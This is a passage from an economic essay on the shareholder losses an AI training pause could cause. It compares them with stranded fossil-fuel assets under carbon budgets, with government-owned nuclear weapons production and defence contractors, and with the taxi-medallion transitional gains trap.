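Share prices also leave out much of what AI produces, such as higher wages or the time that users save. If AI would add half a percentage point to world growth each year, as Georgieva suggests, a two-year delay would leave world output about 1% lower until growth caught up. That loss is about as large as the one in the IMF's crash scenario, and people who own no shares would bear part of it. The estimate is probably too high for a training pause, because it assumes that the whole gain depends on new models.

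## Does the carbon-bubble argument carry over to AI?

Climate campaigners have warned since 2011 that the share prices of coal, oil and gas companies depend on governments failing to act on climate change. Researchers have since estimated the possible losses and tested whether investors took the warning seriously, so the carbon-bubble argument has a much longer record than any argument about an AI pause.

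### From a temperature limit to a share price

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions, called the carbon budget. In December 2010 governments agreed in Cancún to keep warming below 2°C. *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), a report by Carbon Tracker, which studies how climate policy affects investors, combined this target with a carbon budget from climate scientists in Potsdam. For an 80% chance of staying below 2°C, the world could emit 886bn tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050. By 2011 it had emitted 321bn tonnes, which left 565bn.

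Burning the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795bn tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost five times the remaining budget. (Reserves count as proven if their owners are 90% certain of extracting them.) The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves that would release 745bn tonnes, enough to exceed the budget on their own. Stock markets valued these companies, at $7.42tn in total, as if they would sell all their reserves. They could not do so if governments kept their promise, so either the limit would be broken or their share prices would fall.

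Carbon Tracker's headline figure was that up to 80% of listed companies' reserves could become stranded assets, which lose their value early because policy, technology or demand has changed. Carbon Tracker assumed that every owner could burn the same share of its reserves, a fifth. If state-owned producers instead sold nothing and listed companies used the whole carbon budget, only 24% of listed reserves would have to stay in the ground.

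The share of reserves that must stay unused also depends on the fuel and on how much risk governments accept. McGlade and Ekins (2015), in *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, assumed a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. That allows emissions of about 1,100bn tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050, a third of what burning all reserves would release. In their model, it made most economic sense to leave a third of oil reserves, half of gas and over 80% of coal unused until 2050, according to a summary by PRI, an investors' network. Capturing and storing carbon on a large scale from 2025 made little difference. For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, Welsby, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world*, put the unusable share of oil and gas at nearly 60%.

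Most of the carbon that must stay in the ground is coal, so shareholders in oil companies had less to fear than the 80% figure suggests. *Science and the stock market* (Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) applied the percentages from McGlade and Ekins to ExxonMobil's reported oil reserves and found that only 17% would be unburnable.

### Two estimates of the loss

*Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (Mercure et al., 2018) used a joint simulation of the world's economy, energy use and climate to estimate the wealth that would be lost if fuel went unsold. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden et al., 2022) combined the same simulation with data on individual oil and gas fields. When investors expect less demand, they expect a lower oil price, and a field becomes stranded if that price no longer covers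 its costs.

| | Mercure and colleagues | Semieniuk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Oil, gas and coal | 43,439 oil and gas production sites |
| What investors expect at first | Fuel demand as the International Energy Agency projects it | Current policies and 3.5°C of warming |
| What happens instead | Governments adopt policies to stay below 2°C | The EU and East Asia keep their net-zero promises |
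| Period | Up to 2035 | 15 years from 2022 |
| Discount rate | 10% | 6% |
| Present value of the loss | $4tn (range $1tn to $4tn) | $1.4tn |

Both main cases assume that countries with cheap oil, mostly in the Middle East, keep pumping as demand falls. This pushes prices down further and drives producers with higher costs out of business.

Of the $4tn loss, $1tn would occur without any new climate policy, because investors don't expect solar power and electric cars to keep spreading at their present pace. New policies would cause the other $3tn. AI suppliers run a similar risk from new technology. Nvidia's shares fell when DeepSeek seemed to have made training cheap.

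Semieniuk and colleagues also traced the losses through 1.8 million companies to their final owners. Fields in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, account for 39% of the loss, but people and governments in those countries bear 55% of it. Governments worldwide bear about a third of the total loss. The wealthiest tenth of American households bear about 82% of the American loss, but their share equals only 0.4% of their net worth.

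An AI pause could cost shareholders far more. McCluskey's 28% fall in the S&P 500 would cut American household wealth by almost 6%, if shares make up 21% of that wealth and households' shares fall as much as the index. His scenario assumes higher prices than today's, but Nvidia alone actually lost more than $2tn of market value between its peak in October 2026 and 25 November, which is more than the oil estimate. The comparison is rough, because Semieniuk and colleagues count 15 years of lost profits at older prices, while Nvidia's market value includes profits expected long after that.

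Workers and suppliers have more at stake in oil than in AI. For each dollar of lost profit, stranded oil and gas fields would also lose, on average, four dollars of revenue that pays wages and suppliers. At Nvidia, all costs and taxes total less than a dollar for each dollar of profit.

### The timing objection

An oil company can reply that it will sell its reserves before strict limits take effect. In 2011, Shell's proven reserves covered about 11.5 years of production and BP's about 13. A limit that took effect in 2030 would have come too late to affect most of that oil.

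Carbon Tracker's answer was a calculation by the consultancy McKinsey and the Carbon Trust that more than half of a typical oil and gas company's value comes from cash it will earn after the tenth year. Both positions can be true, because if reserves run out after about twelve years, much of the later cash must come from oil the company has not yet proved it can extract. BP had at least another 35 years' worth of unproven reserves. Investors were therefore paying for expected discoveries as well as reserves in the accounts, and those discoveries were more exposed to climate policy.

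Shareholders still lose little if the limits come late, because investors discount distant profits. Suppose an oil company's profits would otherwise stay constant forever. At a 10% discount rate, closing the company after ten years removes 39% of its value, closing it after twenty removes 15%, and closing it after thirty removes 6%. An investor who was sure that the oil industry would end in the 2050s could therefore still pay almost the full price for its shares.

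The objection is weaker for AI. Most calls for a pause concern the next few years, and the fast-growing company in the earlier example gets 74% of its value from cash after year ten, which it couldn't collect before such a pause began. The objection is stronger for the company's existing equipment, because chips can earn back their cost within a few years.

### How investors reacted

*Nature* published the research behind the Potsdam budget in April 2009. Griffin and colleagues found that shares of the 63 largest American oil and gas companies then fell over three days by 1.5% to 2% more than the market, the oil price and other common factors could explain. The press ran hundreds of stories on the subject in 2012 and 2013, but they had almost no immediate effect on share prices. Companies that disclosed reserves lost about 0.3% over the following two weeks. Some analysts had warned that 40%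 to 60% of large energy companies' market value was at risk.

Even the 2009 fall is uncertain. All 63 companies were reacting to the same article, so they provide little more evidence than a single company would. When Griffin and colleagues applied the strictest correction for this, the fall was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant under a milder one. The same problem affects any conclusion drawn from chip share prices on 14 September 2026.

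Coal companies owned most of the carbon at risk, but their shares did not react. According to Griffin and colleagues, investors may have valued them on current output rather than on coal they might mine decades later, and environmental laws had been limiting coal use since the 1970s.

For oil and gas, Griffin and colleagues suggest that investors expected carbon capture to help, governments to delay or pay compensation, and drivers to need petrol for decades. Companies also told investors little, and none of the 63 mentioned unburnable carbon in its latest annual filing. Discounting also predicts a small reaction. If closing an oil company in thirty years would reduce its value today by 6%, a 2% fall is consistent with a rise of about 35 percentage points in the probability of closure, so investors may have taken the article quite seriously and still sold very little.

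Later studies suggest that investors became more cautious. *Carbon Stock Devaluation* compares companies' price-to-book ratios (market value divided by the value of net assets in the accounts). Until 2011, companies in high-emission industries had about the same ratio as others. By 2018, their ratio was about 2 lower, when the average was 4.1. Fast-growing technology companies could explain part of the gap because they have low emissions and high ratios, but the study found a similar pattern after controlling for other characteristics of the shares.

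*Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2020) found that shares of American companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, and that differences in unexpected profits or other known risks did not explain this. If investors demand a higher return for holding polluting companies, they pay less for the same future cash, which fits the valuation gap. But both studies classify companies by industry or emissions, so they provide little evidence about whether investors now expect particular reserves to remain unsold.

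### The limit gave way first

Fossil fuel companies kept looking for new reserves. They spent $674bn in 2012 on finding and developing them, according to *$674 billion annual spend on ‘unburnable’ fossil fuel assets signals failure* (2013) by CCCEP, a British centre for climate economics. In a follow-up published by LSE, Carbon Tracker complained that nobody in the capital markets estimated the probability that governments would keep even some of their promises.

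In 2011, Carbon Tracker used energy projections to estimate that the world would exhaust a carbon budget of 565bn tonnes in 2027. If emissions have followed those projections, only about 6% of that budget will remain at the end of 2026, and the looser budget in McGlade and Ekins will be about half spent. Oil still cost more than $105 a barrel in September 2026, although attacks on Saudi oil facilities had helped to raise the price. So far, the world has come closer to exceeding the stricter budget than to devaluing oil.

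Clark (2011), an environment journalist writing in the Guardian, had already suggested that markets might see little risk in unburnable carbon because the world showed no sign of taking the 2°C target seriously. He hoped that there was a carbon bubble, because "at least a bubble can burst". If investors were right that governments would not act, shares were priced correctly and the climate would suffer.

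### What AI shares with fossil fuels, and what it doesn't

AI share prices reflect a similar forecast. Investors' comments in September 2026 suggest that they thought a binding pause was unlikely, and they may be right. If so, the possibility of a pause does not make the shares overvalued, however much they would fall if one came.

Spending also makes later restraint more expensive in both industries. In autumn 2026 Nvidia was selling data-centre products at a rate of $430bn a year. In the earlier example, customers who own 100 units of equipment and expand by 50% a year will own 225 two years later. A limit that idled a fixed share of the equipment would then idle more than twice as much as it would have at the start.

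Most of the other steps in the climate argument change when they are applied to AI.

| | Fossil fuels | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | Governments agreed on a temperature, which implies a budget in tonnes | Governments have agreed on no limit |
| Source of value | Reserves in the accounts, plus expected discoveries | Current sales, plus expected growth |
| Effect of restraint | Some reserves stay unsold for good | Growth may resume after a pause |
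| Life of equipment | Oil wells 15 to 30 years, pipelines about 50, coal mines over 50 | Chips a few years |
| Existing product | Customers must burn less of it | Customers can keep using it during a training pause |

The most important difference is that AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. Carbon Tracker could add up reserves and compare the total with a budget because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Proposals for AI set thresholds for the computation used in training, but better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. Nobody can add up the models that laboratories plan to build and show that they exceed a safe total. The climate budget also involves a choice about risk, but scientists can calculate what each choice allows. Accepting a 50% chance of success instead of 80% raises the burnable share of reserves from a fifth to a third.

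It's also harder to say what a pause would strand, because AI companies have no counted reserves. Semieniuk and colleagues could identify which oil fields would lose money at a given price. An AI company's contracts for computing capacity are the nearest equivalent to reserves, but they can't be used to work out how much of its future revenue depends on new models.

A carbon budget limits total emissions, so an oil company can't recover its loss by selling the excess oil later. Most proposed AI agreements, however, would eventually end. In the earlier example, a two-year halt that delayed growth without reducing it cost the company 15% of its value. The comparison with stranded oil is closer if strict regulation outlasts the pause, as McCluskey assumes.

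#### Short-lived chips

Mercure gives lifetimes for fossil-fuel equipment that range from two years for shale oil to more than fifty for coal mines. The table shows how much of an asset's value its owner still collects if the asset has to shut down early. It assumes a 10% discount rate, equal income each year, and the five-year chip life from the Nvidia example.

| Asset | Stops after 2 years | Stops after 5 years | Stops after 10 years |
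| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chip, 5-year life | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Oil well, 20-year life | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| Coal mine, 50-year life | 18% | 38% | 62% |

With five years' notice, the owners of today's chips would lose nothing on them, while a mine owner would lose most of the mine's value. A pause that covered only training would also limit losses on chips, because many could still run models for users. But unless the notice persuaded companies to buy fewer chips, they would own a newer and larger stock when the limit took effect, and their advantage over mine owners would disappear.

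Long contracts also offset some of the benefit of short-lived chips. Some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045, long after today's chips will have worn out. Buildings and power connections also outlast chips, although their owners may find other tenants.

#### A pause resembles a ban on exploration

Climate limits restrict the use of fuel that companies have already found. A training pause is more like a ban on looking for new oil. An oil company with twelve years of reserves and constant profits would lose 32% of its value, at a 10% discount rate, if it could not search for more. The other 68% comes from selling the reserves it already has.

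An AI lab would be better off than an oil company in one way, because a model doesn't run out when people use it. But the model's price can fall if competitors catch up, whereas an oil company already sells much the same product as its competitors at a world price.

### From a warning to a reason for delay

Carbon Tracker wrote for pension funds, other investors and financial regulators. It wanted companies to publish the emissions that burning their reserves would produce, and regulators to add them up. Investors who expected climate limits would then have a selfish reason to sell early, and less money would flow into new oil and gas fields. Large potential losses strengthened the campaign's case. Trellis' *Exxon, stranded assets and the new math* describes how ExxonMobil agreed to publish a report on its "carbon asset risk" after negotiating with activist shareholders.

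In the AI debate, large potential losses are mainly an argument against a pause. This differs from the climate debate partly because governments had already promised to limit warming, so campaigners could present stranded assets as a consequence of that promise. Governments have made no such promise about AI, so similar losses look like the result of a new proposal. AI shares also make up a large part of ordinary index funds, which makes it harder for savers to avoid the loss by moving their money elsewhere.

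The two uses overlap. Semieniuk and colleagues warn that investors in rich countries have an incentive to slow the move away from oil and gas, or to lobby for bailouts, because so much of the potential loss would fall on them. McCluskey modelled an AI pause partly to decide what to do with his own shares, the kind of decision Carbon Tracker hoped pension funds would make about carbon.

### Could a warning work for AI investors?

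If investors believed a warning that a pause was likely, share prices would already reflect part of the loss, and the pause itself would be less of a shock. Suppose a pause would cut a company's value from $100bn to $70bn. If investors think there is a 5% chance of a pause, they pay $98.5bn for the company and lose 29% when the pause comes. If they think the chance is 50%, they pay $85bn and lose 18%, and at 80% they pay $76bn and lose 8%. Shareholders who had taken the warning seriously would therefore have less left to protect when governments decided whether to impose a pause.

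AI investors may be easier to warn than oil investors were. The semiconductor index fell 5.9% on the first trading day after the heads of leading laboratories called for a slowdown, more than oil and gas shares moved after the *Nature* article. A pause within a few years also affects today's price more than a limit in 2050. Investors can hardly count on a full bailout. Covering all the oil and gas losses that Semieniuk and colleagues estimate would cost most rich countries no more than 1% to 2% of GDP, whereas McCluskey's $20tn is more than half of American GDP.

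A warning would put more pressure on some companies than on others. When one investor sells shares to another, the company keeps its money. Research cited by Griffin and colleagues suggests that divestment campaigns have had little lasting effect on the value of the companies they targeted. An established oil company can pay for exploration from its sales, but specialist cloud firms need new loans, so nervous investors could quickly slow them down. Anthropic also relied on investors to finance its growth, but its listing left it with enough cash to continue for years.

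The warning is meant to encourage restraint, but it could also speed up training if investors rewarded laboratories for finishing models before a cap. In both loss estimates, producers with cheap oil keep pumping while they still have buyers. A laboratory that expected a cap on training would have a similar reason to hurry, perhaps a stronger one, because it could keep selling a model finished just before the cap for as long as the pause lasted.

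Investors would also need better information. Carbon Tracker could multiply published reserves by the carbon content of each fuel. AI companies would have to disclose how much of their capacity they plan to use for training, how much revenue existing models could earn without successors, and which contracts they could leave during a pause. Anthropic's prospectus covers much of the last item, but Nvidia's accounts don't even separate sales for training from sales for inference.

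## Why did nuclear weapons create so little wealth that disarmament could erase?

The American nuclear stockpile grew from 1,436 warheads in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967, according to *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014), a study of share prices around the early hydrogen-bomb tests. That is about 25% a year. No company owned the warheads, the material inside them or the plants that produced it. The growth therefore didn't make shareholders very rich, as sales growth that fast normally would, or leave them with a lot to lose if governments agreed to disarm.

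### Government plants, run for a fee

A year after the war, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also became the only owner of plants that could produce enough of this material for a bomb. Nobody else could make or possess an atomic weapon without authorisation. The Act banned new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and revoked existing ones with compensation.

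These rules left no market where a company could increase its sales. Every year the president had to decide how much fissionable material the commission would produce and whether it could keep making bombs. A company that found a cheaper way to make plutonium could not look for other customers or charge for a licence. Congress also provided that any later international agreement would override any conflicting parts of the Act. Because the government owned the plants, a disarmament treaty could have closed them without taking anything from a private owner.

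The Atomic Energy Commission hired companies and universities to run its plants and laboratories. *Economy in Government Contracting*, an article from the 1960s, lists DuPont at the Savannah River plutonium plant, Union Carbide at Oak Ridge, and the University of California at the weapons laboratories in Los Alamos and Livermore. Under the contract for the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, the commission paid the contractor a fee to supply staff and manage "Government-owned facilities".

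DuPont, a chemical company, took this arrangement to an extreme when it built and ran the $350m wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so it refused to make a profit on Hanford. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government paid its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, kept all the patents and covered any losses. TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950 that DuPont had only just received its dollar and had reluctantly agreed to build the hydrogen-bomb plant for another dollar.

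Even an ordinary fee creates much less wealth than ownership. Suppose a contractor runs a $350m plant for the government and earns $5m a year for five years. At a 10% discount rate, the contract is worth $19m, or $50m if investors expect the government to renew it for ever. If the contractor instead owned the plant, and investors expected a profit of $35m next year that grew 5% a year, the plant would be worth $700m. Closing it would cost shareholders at least fourteen times as much as losing the contract.

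Congress later relaxed the rules for civil nuclear power. Under *42 USC 2061*, the government still owns all production plants except licensed ones, and a note in the U.S. Code refers to a 1964 law that allowed private ownership of nuclear material. Companies could therefore own reactors and fuel, but not warheads, which remained public property.

### The uranium boom

Mines were the main exception to public ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could have limited mining companies to something like a contractor's income. Under the Act, the government kept the rights to uranium in public land it granted to private owners. The Atomic Energy Commission could demand the ore and pay only for the work of finding and mining it, plus a fair profit, and not for the ore's value in the ground.

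However, the commission needed more uranium quickly, and the Act also allowed it to guarantee prices. In 1951 it fixed a favourable price and offered a $35,000 bonus for new deposits, according to Utah Stories (2022). Invention & Technology's *The Uranium Rush* describes the result as the only mining boom a government has created entirely by itself.

Investors could now bet on the government's demand for bombs by buying shares in uranium companies. A promoter sold the first cheap uranium shares, or penny stocks, in 1953. By the end of 1954, the Utah Securities Commission listed 81 uranium companies, according to the Utah History Encyclopedia's *History of Uranium, Utah*. Utah History to Go's *Uranium Mining in Utah* notes that Salt Lake City became known as the "Wall Street of Uranium Stocks". One New Jersey broker found 50,000 buyers for shares in a single company, and TIME's *The Sure Thing*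 reports that his salesmen told them they couldn't lose.

The wealth in uranium penny stocks was paper wealth. Lees, who interviewed brokers, investors and promoters for *Utah's uranium boom and penny stocks* (1974), found that share prices did not follow profits or production, because the companies had neither. Promoters and brokers were far more likely to make money than the people who bought the shares. TIME's *The Future of Uranium* describes a first wave of buying founded on "paper claims and hope", followed by a second in which penny-stock companies began to merge.

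Most of these shares did not survive past 1958, five years before governments signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests. The boom therefore ended without any disarmament, and most of its small investors had little left to protect by the time of the treaty.

Still, the boom shows how much ownership matters. The same government bought the ore and commissioned the plutonium, and it wanted more of both, but investors could own shares in a uranium mine and not in a plutonium plant, so they speculated on mines. In terms of the oil comparison, they were paying mostly for expected discoveries, much as investors in AI laboratories pay for models that don't exist yet.

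### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Investors could also own companies that supplied other materials for bombs. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel. A colleague who knew refused to tell him, so Alchian looked up the companies that produced the likely metals and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had risen steeply. Alchian circulated a memo that correctly named lithium, and RAND's management made him withdraw it.

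The memo is lost, so Newhard reconstructed the study around Castle Bravo, the 1 March 1954 test of the first American bomb with solid lithium fuel.

| Share (material) | March 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +28% | +461% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | −5% | +64% |
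| Dow Jones index | +2% to 3% | +43% |

The lithium company's share price had already risen 73% in the two months before the test, which Newhard considers a possible sign of insider buying. But investors could have acted on public information, since his own timeline includes a Wall Street Journal article of 28 January that described lithium as the key to a new hydrogen bomb, simpler and cheaper than earlier ones. Manufacturers were also buying more lithium for grease and ceramics, and the company's profit in the first half of 1954 was almost double that of a year earlier. The price clearly responded to good news about lithium, but nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to lithium's use in bombs.

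By the end of the year investors were paying for expected growth, much as they do with AI companies. The accounts that Newhard reproduces imply about 737,500 shares. At $28.75 each, they were worth $21m, or 71 times the year's profit. If that profit had continued for ever without growth, it would have been worth $3m at a 10% discount rate, so expected growth made up about 86% of the price.

Sales grew, but shareholders gained less from the growth than they had hoped. Sales almost quadrupled in two years, while profit took until 1958 to reach 2.6 times its 1954 level and then fell in 1959. Newhard considers the gains of 1954 reasonable in hindsight because of the arms race that followed. That seems generous, since someone who bought at the end of 1954 paid 33 times 1958 profit per share.

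Above all, little shareholder wealth was at stake. If disarmament had destroyed the Lithium Corporation, its shareholders would have lost an amount equal to about 6% of what the government had spent on Hanford. The bigger suppliers had less at stake relative to their size. Newhard left DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse out of his comparison because they sold too many other products for their share prices to respond to news about nuclear materials.

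The lithium share's price also offers weak evidence of how investors saw nuclear restraint. On 29 March 1954 the Wall Street Journal reported demands for an end to nuclear tests, and by the next day the share was about 2% below its price before the weekend. On 31 March the paper reported that Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, had refused to press the United States to stop testing. By 8 April the share had risen by a third. Investors may have been relieved, but two other lithium producers also published optimistic news that week, and the share had moved almost as much in March without any talk of a ban.

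### What today's contractors have at stake

Private companies now build most of the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry Western warheads, so a disarmament treaty could lower their share prices. *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), a report by campaigners against nuclear weapons, identifies 25 companies heavily involved in this work. Banks, pension funds and other investors held $709bn of these companies' shares and bonds in 2025, up from the $514bn reported in the previous edition.

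This total is about a fifth of Nvidia's value, and most of it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, because it counts the whole of each company, including Boeing's airliners and Honeywell's industrial equipment. But it omits small shareholdings, because Muñoz and Snyder list only investors with at least 0.5% of a company's shares or bonds.

Spending on the weapons gives a better idea of the nuclear part. Nuclear-armed states spent just over $100bn on their arsenals in 2024. If all of it had gone to listed companies that kept 10% as profit, they would have earned about $10bn. At a 10% discount rate, profits of $10bn a year would be worth $100bn without growth, or $200bn if they grew 5% a year for ever. Even $200bn is only a tenth of the market value Nvidia lost between its October peak and 25 November 2026. That estimate is also too high, because some of the money pays soldiers and scientists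 or goes to state-owned companies.

#### Northrop Grumman and the Sentinel missile

The American company Northrop Grumman is a good test of how much a contractor's share price depends on nuclear weapons. It is developing Sentinel, the next US land-based long-range missile, and makes the B-21 bomber and rocket motors for the Trident submarine missile. The US government accounted for 84% of its sales in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*.

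Northrop Grumman's shares traded at $530.20 on 20 October 2026 (RTTNews, *Northrop Grumman Q3 Profit Rises*, 2026), which makes the company worth about $75bn. The table compares it with the two AI companies. The last row applies Damodaran's test to annualised third-quarter results.

| | Northrop Grumman, 20 October | Nvidia, 2 December | Anthropic, offer price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | $75bn | $3.66tn | $1.50tn |
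| Value / annualised third-quarter sales | 1.7 | 7.9 | 22 |
| Part of the value that depends on growth | 40% | 29% | 84% |

By this test, growth makes up more of Northrop's price than of Nvidia's, which counts against the view that contractors hold only a flow of contracts. The discount rate explains some of the difference. Northrop's sales are unusually safe, with a record $110bn order backlog, about two and a half years of sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOC Stock Eyes Third Green Week* (2026). If investors accept a 6% return on such a company, its present profit justifies almost the whole price. But its shareholders also expect new contracts. Kathy Warden, the chief executive, told them that Sentinel would be a "key growth driver" throughout the 2030s.

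They would still lose little if a treaty cancelled the missile. Suppose Sentinel would bring in $5bn a year for twenty years, of which Northrop would keep 10%. That profit is worth about $4.3bn today, or 6% of the company's market value. In the earlier examples, Nvidia would lose 64% of its value if its customers permanently stopped expanding. The government could also spend the savings on other weapons that Northrop makes. Sentinel accounted for $2bn of the company's $16.4bn in new orders in the third quarter, and parts for the F-35 fighter accounted for $1.3bn.

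An AI laboratory could not fall back on one large customer as Northrop can. Northrop's buyer can replace a cancelled order with one for another of the company's many products. Anthropic sells versions of one product, and its customers are companies that can leave at short notice.

### Arsenals without shareholders

Private wealth does not seem to have been the main obstacle to nuclear disarmament. The American stockpile grew almost 22-fold in the fourteen years to 1967, even though the government owned every warhead and the plants that made the plutonium.

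DuPont, which operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, asked to leave in September 1945, within weeks of the end of the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and the secretary of war pleaded with the company's president to stay. DuPont refused, and General Electric took over the plant. DuPont had nothing to gain from making plutonium and could withdraw, but it couldn't end production while the government still wanted bombs.

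Russia is a similar case. Muñoz and Snyder could find no private financiers behind its arsenal, either because state-controlled companies do the work or because too little is public to identify the companies. Russia has still kept its weapons. Its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either country's arsenal.

Governments wanted the weapons mainly because they feared their enemies, but many people also depended on the work. The construction camp at Hanford housed up to 51,000 people, and DuPont and the army built permanent homes nearby for another 17,500. Whether or not anyone owned shares, scientists at the weapons laboratories and officers in the missile forces had careers to protect.

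Contractors also have reason to lobby over sums that are small relative to their market value. Muñoz and Snyder put the potential value of Northrop's outstanding nuclear contracts at $16bn or more. A 10% margin would yield $1.6bn of profit, only 2% of the company's market value but enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. Honeywell holds at least $75bn of such contracts and General Dynamics at least $28bn. Airbus shares ownership of the companies that build France's nuclear missiles, and in November 2025 its chairman publicly urged European countries to acquire new nuclear weapons.

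Arms companies have also lobbied to be classed as sustainable investments, and Muñoz and Snyder think this has worked. In December 2025 the European Commission clarified that its list of weapons prohibited for sustainable funds does not include nuclear weapons. Since 2025, several banks and pension funds have relaxed their own bans. Lobbying may be only part of the reason, since the war in Ukraine has made many Europeans more supportive of defence. The Danish pension fund PFA cited rising global tensions when it changed its policy.

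Nuclear weapons threatened far more wealth than they created, so shareholders in other industries had a financial reason to want restraint. In *No Shock Waves through Wall Street?*, Finer found that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares of companies based in places that experts and the public considered likely targets did worse than others. He did not measure how shares responded to the prospect of disarmament, but a treaty that made war less likely should have helped the same companies. AI investors face a harder choice, because an ordinary index fund could lose heavily from either a serious AI accident or a pause.

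## Does wealth at risk stop governments and companies from restraining AI?

Shareholders can lose heavily from a pause without ever having made much money from AI. If the share price already reflected years of expected growth when they bought, they earn an ordinary return while the growth arrives and take a large loss if it doesn't. The economist Gordon Tullock used this reasoning in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) to explain why governments find it hard to end privileges that no longer make their owners rich.

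### The taxi licence

Tullock's main example was the taxi licence, which New York calls a medallion. The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* explains that when a city fixes the number of licences and demand for taxis grows, licence owners earn more at their passengers' expense. Other drivers then bid up the price of a licence until it includes the higher earnings they expect.

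Suppose drivers can earn $50,000 a year in another job and $80,000 with a taxi licence. At a 10% discount rate, the extra $30,000 a year makes the licence worth $300,000. A driver who received a licence free can sell it and keep that gain. The buyer earns $80,000 too, but $30,000 of that is just a 10% return on the purchase price. If the city then lets anyone drive a taxi, the licence becomes worthless and the buyer loses $300,000 without ever having earned more than a normal return.

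Real medallions cost more, and one sold for $1.26m, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. To justify that price at a 10% discount rate, a buyer would need $126,000 of extra income a year, or $63,000 in the first year if it grew 5% a year after that. Tullock's theory implies that buyers earn only a normal return, but this holds only if the price they pay already includes all later growth. Medallion prices rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, or about 9% a year, so many people who bought during that period probably did better.

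Anthropic's value more than doubled between May and 3 December 2026, which mostly benefited people who already owned shares. Someone who bought on 3 December had paid for future growth and had not yet gained anything. As early owners sell, more of the losses from a pause would fall on people whom AI has not made rich.

Ending a limit on taxis gives passengers cheaper rides. A pause in AI development, by contrast, would take something from AI's customers as well as its investors, and they could not see its main benefit, preventing a disaster. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concludes that governments should think twice before creating licences they can hardly ever abolish. Applied to AI, this would favour restraint before more people put their savings into AI companies' shares.

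### Who has most reason to resist?

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. They expect the hardest fights, which they call "existential politics", when owners could completely lose something of central importance to them.

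Owners can defend themselves by lobbying. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200m a year on climate lobbying. Owners also have structural power, meaning politicians avoid harming an important industry even when nobody lobbies them.

Lobbying favours owners with large stakes. Suppose a pause would cost one company $300bn. Spending $200m on lobbying against it would pay off if that lowered the probability of a pause by more than 0.07 percentage points. The saver in the earlier example would lose $27,800 from a $100,000 index fund, so the same reduction would be worth about $19 to them. Small shareholders therefore have little reason to organise, and any influence they have on policy will probably come through structural power.

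Few owners of AI assets would face a complete loss in a training pause. The exceptions are laboratories that could no longer pay for their computing contracts and specialist cloud firms with heavy debts. The theory therefore predicts that these companies would resist a pause most fiercely, while Nvidia would resist it somewhat and hyperscalers less.

The positions company heads took in September 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report of Huang's position, and The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports the others.

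| Company head | Position on a slowdown | Likely effect of a training pause on the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against: "Run as fast as you can" | Large loss of chip sales |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Indicated agreement | Smaller loss, and a chance to spend less |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For, if coordinated | Large loss of expected growth |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For | Large loss of expected growth |

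Huang and Nadella took the positions their shareholders' interests would suggest, and the heads of the two laboratories did the opposite. One explanation is that the laboratory heads were asking for something much milder than a pause. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, offered another when he said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established company seeks rules that hold back newer competitors. A slowdown that protected the leaders' position could cost their shareholders less than a race they might lose.

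### When investors doubt a policy

If investors don't believe a pause will come, companies keep building, and a later pause would idle more equipment. A government that would have accepted the loss at the start may refuse a bigger one later, which would prove the investors right.

Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) model a related problem in climate policy in *All or nothing*. In their model, lobbying or the need for revenue gives a government a reason to depart from its announced carbon tax, which strands investors' assets. Investors who foresee this ignore the announcement and plan for the tax they expect the government to end up setting. The only lasting outcomes are then no carbon tax or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. Neither strands any assets, because investors are no longer surprised.

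In the model, which of the two outcomes occurs depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources, not on that of energy companies. AI's main assets are chips and AI models, which, unlike land and fossil resources, companies make and soon replace. Sites with large power connections are the main exception. If the result also applied to AI, limits on AI might meet less lasting resistance than climate policy, but a model of the energy sector is weak evidence for that.

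### Growth, markets and China

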